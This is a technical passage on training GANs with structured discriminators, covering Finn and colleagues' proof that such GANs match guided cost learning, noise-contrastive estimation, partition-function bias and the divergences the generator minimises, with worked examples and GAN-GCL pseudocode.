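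The generator affects how accurately a finite dataset can locate the optimum, even when it doesn't change the optimum itself. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that the estimation error depends on the noise distribution, and recommend noise that resembles the data. Goodfellow notes that models trained against very simple noise often underfit badly, because a classifier can recognise such noise without learning much about the data. A generator that improves during training should reduce this problem. When the noise matches the data exactly, the large-sample squared error for a normalised model is twice that of maximum likelihood if there are as many noise samples as data points, and 1.1 times if there are ten times as many. So learning can continue after the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

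But the structured discriminator has a harder function to learn. *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2019) trains one against a generator with a known density and describes log q as an "example-dependent bias term". Because the discriminator subtracts this term, the energy-based model must reproduce everything the generator has learned, as well as the remaining difference between the generator and the data. An unrestricted discriminator has to learn only that difference, which shrinks toward zero as the generator improves.

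With three trajectories this makes little difference, but for images it can cause numerical problems. In *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image generators using a discriminator of the same form, where p_θ is the model being trained and q is a frozen copy of the original. They note that log densities can reach magnitudes around a thousand. If a log density of −3,000 is wrong by just 1%, the log-odds shift by 30, which can push D to within about one part in ten trillion of 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat and the gradient nearly vanishes.

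Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-odds by a factor β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. For a suitable weighting of the two halves of the loss, the optimum is then

$$p_\theta(x) \propto q(x)^{1-1/\beta}\,p(x)^{1/\beta}$$

The generator's density drops out at β = 1, as before, but remains at any smaller β, so this remedy removes the independence from that density that motivated the construction.

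Finn and colleagues conjectured that the independence "may significantly improve the stability of training", but the largest relevant experiment doesn't support this. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks, varying dozens of design choices. They found that subtracting the log probability of each action from the discriminator's log-odds significantly hurt performance.

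Orsini and colleagues attribute most of the damage to combining the subtraction with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses samples from earlier policies. A likely explanation is that the discriminator had the wrong q, because the subtracted density belonged to the current policy while many of the samples came from older ones. Guided cost learning avoids this mismatch by averaging the densities of all the policies that contributed samples. The study measured how well and how quickly the agents learned to imitate, although the purpose of the subtraction, as they acknowledge, was to recover a reward. The results are therefore evidence against the subtraction as an easy way to improve training, but they are not evidence against the cost it recovers.

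### Which generators have a known density

The discriminator needs log q for the demonstrations as well as for the generator's own samples. We must therefore be able to compute the generator's density at samples it did not produce, and recording how it produced its own samples is not enough. Any error in log q also causes an error in the learned cost, because the discriminator adjusts the cost to compensate.

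Autoregressive models meet this requirement exactly, because the probability of a sample is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the phrase has probability 0.01. Zheng and colleagues note that a single pass through the network can score an existing sample. Generating a new one is slower, because the work grows with the number of pieces.

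Normalising flows offer both a computable density and fast sampling. A flow passes noise z through a series of invertible functions, which together form a function g, so one can run it backwards from any sample x to the noise that would have produced it. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula

$$q(x) = q_0(g^{-1}(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

where q₀ is the density of the noise and the determinant measures how much g stretches or compresses space around x. A flow that doubled a single number, for instance, would spread the same probability over twice the length and so halve the density. Computing the determinant of a large matrix is normally expensive, but flows use functions whose matrices of derivatives are triangular, and the determinant is then just the product of the diagonal entries. Gao and colleagues used a flow called Glow as their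 generator. They warn that invertibility limits what a flow can represent, and that it may fit the data poorly as a result.

One could fit a generator of either kind directly to the data by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. But Finn and colleagues argue that a flexible energy function is much easier to design than an equally flexible generator with a computable density. The energy function can then capture the data more accurately, and the generator can concentrate on samples that have high probability under the energy function.

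The usual stochastic policies in reinforcement learning also have simple densities. A policy over discrete actions outputs their probabilities, and one over continuous actions usually outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Deterministic policies have no such density, so Orsini and colleagues could test the subtraction with only two of their four reinforcement learning algorithms. The density of a whole trajectory also includes the environment's transition probabilities. These are usually unknown, but they cancel from the log-odds if the model of the expert includes them too.

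An ordinary GAN generator doesn't provide a density q(x) that can be computed, as *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes in contrasting it with normalising flows. Computing q(x) would require finding every noise input that leads to x, and the network has no inverse. Often the density doesn't even exist. For example, a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, can only reach a thin surface within the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated likelihoods for their generators by placing a small Gaussian around each generated sample, but cautioned that these estimates have high variance and work poorly in high dimensions.

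Diffusion models, which generate a sample by removing noise in many small steps, fall in between. Zheng and colleagues approximate their log-likelihood with a lower bound because the exact calculation is cumbersome. This difficulty matters for imitation learning because many recent robot policies use diffusion or the closely related flow matching. According to *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), computing the likelihood of a diffusion policy is numerically fragile and takes orders of magnitude more computation than for a Gaussian policy. *Reparameterization Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several approximations and one specialised design, GenPO, that makes the likelihood exact.

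Another workaround, in *π_RL* (2025), replaces the probability of the final action with the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps, which is easy to compute. This is enough to train a policy on a known reward, but a structured discriminator would also have to score the demonstrations, which record only the expert's actions and no denoising steps.

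## The proof of the equivalence

Finn and colleagues prove that a GAN with a structured discriminator follows the same gradients as guided cost learning. They consider each trainable part in turn, first the normaliser Z, then the cost and then the generator. The proof uses exact averages over the data density p and the generator's density q, so sampling error does not affect it.

Two mixtures of densities appear throughout:

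$$\mu(\tau) = \tfrac12 p(\tau) + \tfrac12 q(\tau), \qquad \tilde\mu(\tau) = \tfrac12\,\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{Z} + \tfrac12 q(\tau)$$

The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and generated trajectories, so μ is the true density of its training samples. Nobody can compute μ, because p is unknown. Replacing p with the current model gives μ̃, which depends only on known quantities. In this notation the structured discriminator is

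$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))/Z}{2\tilde\mu(\tau)}, \qquad 1-D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)}{2\tilde\mu(\tau)}$$

### The normaliser

Putting these two expressions into the discriminator's cross-entropy loss gives

$$L_D = \log Z + \mathbb{E}_{p}[c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log\tilde\mu] + 2\log 2$$

Both halves of the loss contain log μ̃, averaged over the data in one and over generated samples in the other. The two averages add up to twice the average of log μ̃ over μ. Finn and colleagues leave out the constant 2 log 2, which does not affect the gradients.

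Z appears in the first term and inside μ̃. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

$$\frac1Z - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{Z^2\,\tilde\mu}\right] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{\tilde\mu}\right]$$

The right-hand side has the form of an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with samples drawn from μ and their density estimated by μ̃.

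This is not yet a formula for Z, because μ̃ also contains Z. Dividing both sides by Z turns the equation into a simpler condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[D_\theta] = \tfrac12$$

Half of the training samples are real, so at the Z that minimizes the loss, the discriminator's average output is also one half. Increasing Z lowers D on every sample, from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so only one value of Z gives this average. Gradient descent moves towards that value because the derivative of the loss with respect to log Z is 1 − 2E_μ[D]. If the average output is above one half, the derivative is negative, so the next step raises log Z, which lowers the outputs.

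In the example of the robot with three routes, exp(−c) is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. Suppose the policy takes each route a third of the time, while the expert takes A and B half the time each. With Z = 1, the discriminator outputs 0.75, 0.6 and 0.43, and their average over the mixture is 0.63. The average falls to one half at Z = 1.79, where the outputs are 0.63, 0.46 and 0.30. This estimate is slightly higher than the true partition function, 1.75, because μ̃ contains the model's density in place of the expert's.

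### The cost

Differentiating the same loss with respect to the cost parameters θ, with Z fixed, gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_D = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\theta c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{Z\,\tilde\mu}\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta\right]$$

The fraction in the second term equals 2D. Splitting the average over μ into its two halves then gives a version that is easier to read:

$$\nabla_\theta L_D = \mathbb{E}_{p}[(1-D_\theta)\nabla_\theta c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[D_\theta\nabla_\theta c_\theta]$$

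A descent step lowers the cost of demonstrations and raises the cost of generated trajectories. The change is largest for those that the discriminator misclassifies.

Guided cost learning also adds the demonstrations to its samples, so its loss needs an estimate p̃ of their density:

$$L_{\mathrm{GCL}} = \mathbb{E}_{p}[c_\theta] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{\frac12\tilde p + \frac12 q}\right]$$

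Finn and colleagues now make two choices. They substitute the current model, exp(−c)/Z, for p̃, which turns the denominator into μ̃. They also treat μ̃ as a constant when they differentiate. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{GCL}} = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\theta c_\theta] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\exp(-c_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta/\tilde\mu]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\exp(-c_\theta)/\tilde\mu]}$$

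The two gradients are the same only at the Z that minimises the discriminator's loss, where the denominator of the second term equals Z.

The expert's density is unknown, so the proof has to use an estimate in its place. The current model is a natural choice because it needs no separate fitting and improves along with the cost. Guided cost learning used a Gaussian estimate, with which the denominators would not match, so the proof applies to a close variant of the published algorithm.

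Using the model also keeps the importance weights small. The weight exp(−c)/μ̃ equals 2ZD, and D is at most 1, so no weight can exceed twice the average. When the policy takes route A only 1% of the time, dividing by q alone gives that route a weight of 100, while dividing by μ̃ gives about 3.4 if Z is 1.75.

The proof holds μ̃ constant because μ̃ describes where the samples came from, and changing the cost doesn't change the origin of existing samples. The estimate μ̃ depends on θ only because it uses the model's density in place of the expert's.

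Differentiating μ̃ as well, with Z fixed, would multiply each sample's contribution to the second term by 1 − D. When the model, the generator and the data already agree, D is one half everywhere and the correct gradient is zero. The altered gradient would be half the average of ∇c over the demonstrations, so training would move away from the correct solution.

The shared gradient is −0.02 for route A, 0.12 for route B and −0.10 for route C. The exact likelihood gradient has the same signs but is larger in magnitude, at −0.07, 0.21 and −0.14, again because μ̃ is only an estimate of μ.

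### The generator

The generator minimises the sum of the two standard losses, which is the average of the discriminator's log-odds with the sign reversed. The log-odds are −c − log Z − log q, so

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1-D_\theta) - \log D_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[c_\theta] - H(q) + \log Z$$

where H(q) is the generator's entropy. Z belongs to the discriminator and stays fixed while the generator trains. What remains is expected cost minus entropy, the policy loss of guided cost learning. If Z equals the true partition function, L_G is exactly KL(q‖p_θ), the divergence from the generator to the model. If it doesn't, the two differ by a constant.

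In this step, the gradient moves the generator towards the distribution defined by the current cost, even if the discriminator isn't optimal. With an unrestricted discriminator, a comparable result holds only when the discriminator is optimal.

GAN training normally freezes the discriminator while the generator updates, but here D contains the generator's own density q. For the summed loss, freezing log q doesn't change the first gradient step, because the term this removes is the average of ∇log q over q, which is always zero. Over many steps, however, a generator trained against an old density q_old frozen inside D would minimise the average of c + log q_old, and the best solution would be to repeat the single trajectory where that sum is lowest. An implementation therefore has to recompute log q as the policy changes.

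The minimax loss alone doesn't split into cost and entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1-D_\theta)] = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{Z\,q}\right)\right]$$

The cost and the density are now inside the same logarithm. If the generator produces two trajectories equally often and their log-odds are −5 and −10, their costs differ by 5, and their contributions to the summed loss also differ by 5. Under the minimax loss they contribute −0.0067 and −0.00005, so the policy gets almost no information about which one has the lower cost.

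### The divergence that the generator minimises

When the discriminator is optimal, the model p_θ equals the data density p, and the generator minimises KL(q‖p). The original GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q). *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that the original GAN generator does not maximise likelihood, even in this idealised case.

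The summed loss changes the divergence whether or not the discriminator is structured. Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, used the same loss with an ordinary discriminator to sharpen low-resolution images, and proved that it minimises KL(q‖p). Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived the gradient of each half of the loss when the optimal discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step. The minimax half gives the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), and the −log D half gives the gradient of KL(q‖p) − 2JS. Adding them cancels the JS terms and leaves the gradient of KL(q‖p).

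*Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that the second expression as a whole equals 2KL(μ‖p), which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Arjovsky and Bottou had thought the negative sign in the expression looked like a fault, since it seems to push the generator away from the data.

All of these divergences are zero when the generator matches the data, so the choice between them matters only when the generator can't do so. Gleave and Toyer argue that the two losses can be added because they have the same fixed point. Shannon and colleagues point out that this is true in general only if the generator is flexible enough to reproduce the data.

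Suppose an expert passes an obstacle 3 metres to the left half of the time and 3 metres to the right the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 metre on each side. The policy can produce only a single Gaussian over sideways position. It could keep to the right, matching the expert's behaviour on that side. Or it could match the expert's overall mean and variance, which centres it on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 3.2 metres. The table gives each divergence for both policies, and lower is better:

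| Generator minimises | Divergence | Keeps to one side | Centred on the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − D) | 2JS | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| −log D | KL(q‖p) − 2JS | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| log(1 − D) − log D | KL(q‖p) | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| −log q over the data (maximum likelihood) | KL(p‖q) | 8.31 | 0.46 |

KL(p‖q) is large when the policy rarely does something the expert does often, while KL(q‖p) is large when the policy often does something the expert rarely does, such as driving into the obstacle. Ignoring one of the expert's two routes adds only log 2, or about 0.69, to KL(q‖p). Finn and colleagues use this difference to argue for adversarial training even when maximum likelihood training is possible.

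Shannon and colleagues tested the theory on a similar problem, fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. They updated the discriminator five times for each generator step and compared the generator's mean and standard deviation with the minimum of each divergence. With each loss, the generator ended near the minimum of the corresponding divergence, which for the summed loss was KL(q‖p). They suggest replacing −log D with the summed loss, since the two behave similarly and KL(q‖p) is better understood.

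It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Shannon and colleagues also examined StyleGAN, an image generator trained with a version of the −log D loss, and saw no substantial tendency to ignore parts of the data. The choice of divergence has the most effect when the generator is far too simple for the data, as it was in their toy problem.

The result for KL(q‖p) also requires the two densities to overlap. Sønderby and colleagues argue that natural images and generated ones often occupy thin regions that barely overlap. The divergence can then be infinite, and many discriminators are almost optimal but give the generator different gradients. Arjovsky and Bottou found evidence of this separation when they froze an image generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and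 its samples looked good.

A structured discriminator avoids part of this problem. Its generator must have a density, and any finite cost gives every trajectory some probability, so KL(q‖p_θ) can be finite even when KL(q‖p) is infinite. But the more closely the model fits data confined to a thin region, the higher the costs outside that region must be.

### The matching parts and the algorithm

The three derivations give the following correspondence:

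| GAN with a structured discriminator | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|
| Real sample | Demonstrated trajectory |
| Generator | Policy together with its environment |
| Network output, before the bias and log q | Minus the cost, −c |
| Trainable bias | −log Z |
| Known generator density q | Sampling density in the importance weights |
| 2D for a given sample | Importance weight divided by Z |
| Discriminator's gradient in θ | Gradient of the importance-weighted loss |
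| Generator's summed loss | Expected cost minus entropy, plus log Z |

The two algorithms still estimate Z differently. Guided cost learning computes a new estimate from each batch of samples, while the GAN learns Z as a parameter that carries over from one step to the next. The gradients therefore match exactly only when that parameter is optimal for the current cost and generator.

Fu and colleagues named the adversarial version GAN-GCL. The background section of their paper gives the policy's reward with the wrong sign, as log(1 − D) − log D, which would train the policy to produce trajectories that the discriminator rejects. The appendix has the correct sign. In the pseudocode below, b is the trainable bias, and log q(τ) is the log-probability of a whole trajectory. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, log q(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's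 actions.

```text
Input: expert demonstrations
Initialise the cost network c, the bias b and the policy

Repeat until training ends:

    Run the policy and collect a batch of trajectories

    Discriminator step (repeat one or more times):
        Take equal numbers of demonstrations and policy trajectories
        For each trajectory τ, compute
            u(τ) = -c(τ) + b - log q(τ)
            D(τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(-u(τ)))
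        Loss = average of -log D(τ) over the demonstrations
             + average of -log(1 - D(τ)) over the policy trajectories
        Update c and b to reduce the loss, keeping log q fixed

    Policy step:
        Reward R(τ) = log D(τ) - log(1 - D(τ))
                    = -c(τ) + b - log q(τ)
        Update the policy to increase the average of R(τ),
        recomputing log q whenever the policy changes

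Return the cost c and the policy
```

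## When the discriminator's loss departs from maximum likelihood

MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning fits the cost by maximum likelihood. The proof equates the discriminator's gradient with an importance-weighted estimate of the likelihood gradient, and this estimate uses the current model in place of the expert's unknown density. The model is still wrong during training, so the discriminator's gradient generally differs from the likelihood gradient.

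### The gap between the two gradients

Write p̂ for exp(−c)/Z, where Z is the discriminator's fitted value and not necessarily the true partition function. Rearranging the discriminator's gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_D = \sum_\tau \big(p(\tau)-\hat p(\tau)\big)\,\big(1-D_\theta(\tau)\big)\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau)$$

The exact likelihood gradient is the same sum without the factor 1 − D and with the properly normalised model p_θ in place of p̂. The factor equals q/(p̂ + q), so it shrinks the contribution of any trajectory that the generator produces much less often than the model predicts.

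Take the earlier example in which the expert follows three trajectories with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose training starts from a flat cost, c = 0 for every trajectory. The true Z is then 3 and the model gives each trajectory a probability of one third. The table shows the gradient with respect to each trajectory's cost:

| Gradient | Fitted Z | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
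|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, generator at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.37 | 0.122 | 0.002 | −0.124 |
| The same, with ten generated samples per real one | 3.07 | 0.236 | −0.023 | −0.212 |
| Discriminator, generator equal to the model | 3 | 0.133 | −0.017 | −0.117 |
| Exact likelihood | 3 | 0.267 | −0.033 | −0.233 |

For the second trajectory, the top row even has the wrong sign. The expert takes this trajectory 30% of the time and its probability under the model is 33%, so a likelihood step raises its cost. But the fitted Z is too large, which makes p̂ 0.297, just under the expert's 0.3, so the discriminator's step lowers the cost very slightly.

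If the generator's distribution equals the model's, D is one half everywhere and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient. This factor of one half is harmless because a larger learning rate compensates for it. When the cost is correct, both gradients are zero for any generator.

The second row uses a discriminator of the form p̂/(p̂ + νq), where ν is the number of generated samples per real one. The factor in the gradient becomes νq/(p̂ + νq), which tends to one as ν grows, so the discriminator's gradient tends to the likelihood gradient. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, with enough noise samples, a normalised model has the same estimation error as under maximum likelihood, whatever the noise distribution.

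The weight on each generated sample is νD, so it can't exceed ν. As ν grows, this limit loosens and the weight approaches the ordinary importance weight p̂/q, which can be very large. The limit therefore keeps the discriminator's gradient stable but also makes it differ from the maximum likelihood gradient. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) proposes scaling up the noise magnitude inside the objective, which requires little or no extra computation. If the number of samples stays the same, though, the larger weights may fall on only a few of them.

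### Bias in the partition function

Finn and colleagues write that their estimate of Z is unbiased and "does not rely on any assumptions about the generator", but it is unbiased only under an assumption about the data. Averaging exp(−c)/μ̃ over the true mixture μ gives the partition function only if μ̃ equals μ, which requires the stand-in for the expert's density to be correct.

With the flat cost and the first generator, using the normalised model as the stand-in gives an estimate of 3.17 for Z, whose true value is 3. The discriminator's stand-in, which depends on Z, gives 3.37. Both figures come from exact averages, so more samples would not bring them closer to 3. The plain estimate from the first section, which averages exp(−c)/q over the generator's samples alone, is right on average in this example, but nothing limits how large its weights can get.

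Guided cost learning has another bias because its loss contains the logarithm of an estimate of Z. Suppose a batch holds one sample from the first generator. The ratio exp(−c)/q is 5, 3.33 or 2, depending on the trajectory, and averages 3. Its logarithm averages 1.03, which is 0.07 less than log 3. For a single sample, this gap equals the KL divergence from the generator to the model, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples. A discriminator avoids this bias because its loss averages over individual trajectories and Z is a parameter that is fixed across the batch.

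Learning Z as a parameter doesn't by itself cause the gap from maximum likelihood. Dai and Du describe a loss by Sander and colleagues that starts from the identity

$$\log Z = \min_a\,\{a + Z e^{-a} - 1\}$$

The right-hand side reaches its minimum at a = log Z, where the gradient for the cost is the exact likelihood gradient. Because the right-hand side is linear in Z, samples from the generator give an unbiased estimate of it. The drawback is again the exponential, which can overflow and gives the estimate a high variance when energies vary widely. A classifier's loss has neither problem, so departing from maximum likelihood has a practical benefit.

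Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, traces the discriminator's estimate of Z to older work in statistics and physics. For a fixed cost, the earlier condition that D averages one half means that the fitted Z balances the classifier's two kinds of error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[D_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[1-D_\theta]$$

The same condition defines optimal bridge sampling, a statistical method for estimating normalising constants, and Bennett's acceptance-ratio method, which physicists developed to compute differences in free energy. But the optimality result requires the real samples to come from the model whose constant is being estimated. In inverse reinforcement learning, the real samples are the expert's demonstrations, so this requirement is met only once the cost function is correct.

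Finn and colleagues also describe their procedure as consistent even if the generator never learns to match the data, and this is true despite the bias in Z. They contrast it with an earlier method by Kim and Bengio, which doesn't use the generator's density and replaces the model average in the likelihood gradient with a plain average over generated samples. If the cost is already correct but the generator's probabilities are still 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the structured discriminator's gradient is zero, while the plain average gives a gradient of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, which moves the cost away from the correct values.

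### Noise-contrastive estimation with a trained generator

The guarantee of consistency comes from noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which has the same loss. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) introduced the method with a fixed noise distribution, so *f-GAN* (2016) describes it as a GAN with a fixed generator, typically a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the data.

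The consistency theorem in Gutmann and Hyvärinen's 2012 paper assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. The estimate then converges to that setting as the dataset grows, under three conditions:

- The noise has nonzero density wherever the data do.
- The loss on a finite sample approaches its expected value at the same rate for all parameter settings.
- A matrix built from the derivatives of the model's log density has full rank, which rules out directions in which the parameters can change without changing the model.

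A generator that collapses onto a few trajectories violates the coverage condition. The rank condition fails for almost any neural network, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. It fails even for a simple cost with its own additive constant, because raising the constant and lowering log Z by the same amount leaves the density unchanged. When the rank condition fails, the density can still be correct, though the individual parameters are not unique. The theorem also assumes that the noise distribution stays fixed as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover a generator that changes during training.

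Guided cost learning in its original form is closer to another version of NCE. In ranking NCE, as Dai and Du explain, the model has to pick out one real sample hidden among K noise samples. The probability of a correct choice is

$$\frac{\exp(-c(\tau_0))/q(\tau_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}\exp(-c(\tau_k))/q(\tau_k)}$$

where τ₀ is the real sample. Z cancels, so there is no normaliser to learn. Minimising the negative logarithm of this probability gives the guided cost learning loss for one demonstration, with the demonstration added to the pool of samples, except that every weight uses the generator's density q. Ranking NCE is consistent too, and it needs no estimate of the expert's density. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't provide Z, so anyone who wants normalised probabilities has to estimate it afterwards.

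Departing from maximum likelihood doesn't necessarily make the learned cost less accurate. Exact maximum likelihood has the lowest possible error on large samples, but it is intractable for most costs. The realistic alternative is maximum likelihood with an importance-sampled estimate of the partition function Z. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) cites a 2018 result by Riou-Durand and Chopin that NCE outperforms this alternative.

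### Goodfellow's comparison with maximum likelihood

Goodfellow had worked out much of the relationship in 2014, two years before the equivalence paper. He described NCE, GANs and maximum likelihood as three strategies for the same game, in which a classifier tries to tell real samples from generated ones. Maximum likelihood corresponds to training a model inside the classifier, as NCE does, but also copying that model into the generator after every step.

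Goodfellow calls the copying version self-contrastive estimation and proves that its expected gradient is half the likelihood gradient, as in the third row of the table. The copy has to stay frozen during the step, because if the generator's density changed along with the model's, D would be one half for all parameter values and the gradient would be zero. Each step starts with the generator equal to the model, so the classifier's loss starts at 2 log 2 every time, and a flat loss curve doesn't mean that learning has stopped.

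Copying the model works only if one can draw samples from it and evaluate its density. An energy-based model doesn't allow this directly, so guided cost learning trains a generator to imitate the model. The method can therefore be seen as an approximation to self-contrastive estimation. The difference between its gradient and the likelihood gradient depends on how far the generator's distribution is from the one defined by the current cost.

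*Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (Xu, 2022) drew its noise from past copies of the energy-based model, using Langevin dynamics, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that follows the gradient of the energy. On three image datasets, replacing the copy more often gave better images. This fits Goodfellow's analysis, but the method relies on the Markov chains that a trained generator was meant to avoid.

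Goodfellow found no similar way to train a GAN's generator by maximum likelihood. The generator's gradient can match the likelihood gradient only with the p/q weighting described in the first section, which no discriminator produces within the original game. With a structured discriminator, the cost can approach a maximum-likelihood fit, but the generator still minimises a different divergence.

### Costs that cannot fit the expert

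The theory so far assumes that some cost reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. No available cost does so in the earlier example, where the network must give the first two trajectories equal costs. Maximum likelihood gives each of them a probability of 0.45, the average of the expert's 0.6 and 0.3. The discriminator's fitted costs instead give each a p̂ of 0.43 with one of the example's generators and 0.47 with the other. With the third trajectory's 0.1 included, the totals are 0.96 and 1.04 rather than 1, so the fitted Z is about 4% too high with the first generator and 4% too low with the second.

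However, training should not end at either generator, because the generator's loss is lowest when q equals p_θ, the model defined by the current cost. When they are equal, 1 − D is one half for every trajectory, so the discriminator's gradient is zero exactly where the likelihood gradient is zero. With the generator at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the discriminator also settles on 0.45. The cost therefore satisfies the maximum-likelihood condition at a joint equilibrium, even if it can't fit the expert.

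This is a better defence of the 2016 result than the claim about unbiasedness, but it requires a generator flexible enough to match the model. The linear-Gaussian policies in guided cost learning were not that flexible, so any misfit in the learned costs depended partly on the policy. Using many generated samples per demonstration reduces that dependence, because the factor then approaches one for every trajectory the generator covers.

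### Partial updates

In practice, training never reaches the optimal discriminator between generator steps. It takes one or a few gradient steps on the cost and Z, then some on the policy, and repeats.

An outdated Z mainly slows the learning of the cost. Suppose the generator equals the flat model in the example, but Z is still at its initial value of 1 instead of 3. D is then 0.75 on every trajectory, and the gradient with respect to the three costs is −0.1, −0.175 and −0.225. A descent step therefore raises all three costs, including that of the trajectory the expert takes most often. The differences between the costs move in the right direction, but at a quarter of the rate they would under the likelihood gradient. Much of the step adds the same constant to every cost, which Z should have absorbed.

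This can be far worse with long trajectories. With 100 binary choices and a flat cost, Z is 2^100 and log Z is about 69. The loss's gradient with respect to the estimate of log Z is at most 1 in magnitude, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 needs at least 6,900 steps to raise the estimate from zero to 69, unless the cost network's output shifts to close part of the gap. Until the gap closes, D is close to 1 everywhere, so the demonstrations contribute almost nothing to the cost's gradient, and each step mainly raises the cost of whatever the generator produces.

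One could instead solve for Z directly before each cost update. Martino gives the iteration used in bridge sampling, which for equal numbers of real and generated samples is

$$Z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\exp(-c)/(\exp(-c)+Zq)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[q/(\exp(-c)+Zq)\big]}$$

For the flat cost and the first generator, Z goes from 1 to 3.61, then 3.35, then 3.37. This would satisfy the proof's condition on Z almost exactly, at least on the samples in the batch.

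If the cost is outdated, the generator instead moves towards the distribution that this cost defines, which may not resemble the expert's at all. Goodfellow explains that, in GANs generally, the generator should minimise the value of the game against the best possible classifier, but each step only lowers the value against the current classifier, which is a lower bound on that target. A step can therefore loosen the bound without improving the generator, and training may oscillate.

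The structured discriminator avoids part of this in one special case. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that the NCE loss is convex when the cost is a weighted sum of fixed features and log Z is a free parameter. If some weights reproduce the expert exactly, they minimise the loss for every generator, whereas an ordinary discriminator's optimum changes with the generator. Because the loss is convex, a small enough gradient step can't increase the distance to the correct weights, even if the generator has changed since the last step.

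This gives the conjecture about stability some theoretical support, but only for linear costs that fit the expert. If the cost is a neural network, the loss isn't convex. NCE with fixed noise is still an ordinary optimisation problem, and Goodfellow notes that gradient methods on a smooth, bounded objective reach some critical point. No comparable theorem covers training that alternates between a neural network cost and a neural network policy.

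### How close the generator should be

Adversarial training pushes the generator towards the data, which makes the classification task harder. Chehab and colleagues show that the hardest task is not necessarily the most informative one for NCE, contrary to the usual intuition. They measured the large-sample error of NCE for a fixed total number of real and noise samples, in problems with a single unknown parameter. The best Gaussian noise for estimating the variance of a Gaussian had 3.84 times the variance of the data. The best noise for estimating the mean was off-centre.

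If the noise can have any shape, the optimum has been derived for two limiting cases, when almost all samples come from the noise and when the noise is already very close to the data. The best noise is the data density multiplied by a measure of how strongly the log density at each point responds to the parameters. For a Gaussian's variance θ, this measure is |x² − θ|, so the best noise has zero density one standard deviation from the mean, where a small change in variance leaves the Gaussian's density unchanged.

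*Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) proves that an equal split between noise and data samples is best when the noise distribution matches the data distribution. Otherwise, the best proportion of noise can differ from 50%. The equal batches used in GAN training are therefore a sensible choice near the end of training, if the generator succeeds in matching the data.

It is hard to see how inverse reinforcement learning could use the better noise, because the formula for that noise depends on the unknown data distribution and on the derivatives of the correct model. The analysis also covers only normalised models. In addition, the user usually wants a policy that imitates the expert, so matching the data is useful for more than estimating the cost. The result is mainly evidence against the assumption that a perfectly matched generator is also the ideal source of samples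 for learning a cost.

A generator whose distribution is much too far from the data distribution is a more serious problem. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density chasm and reports that classifiers fail to estimate the ratio of two densities whenever the KL divergence between them exceeds about 20 nats. Almost any boundary between two such distributions classifies the samples perfectly, so good and bad estimates of the ratio have nearly the same loss.

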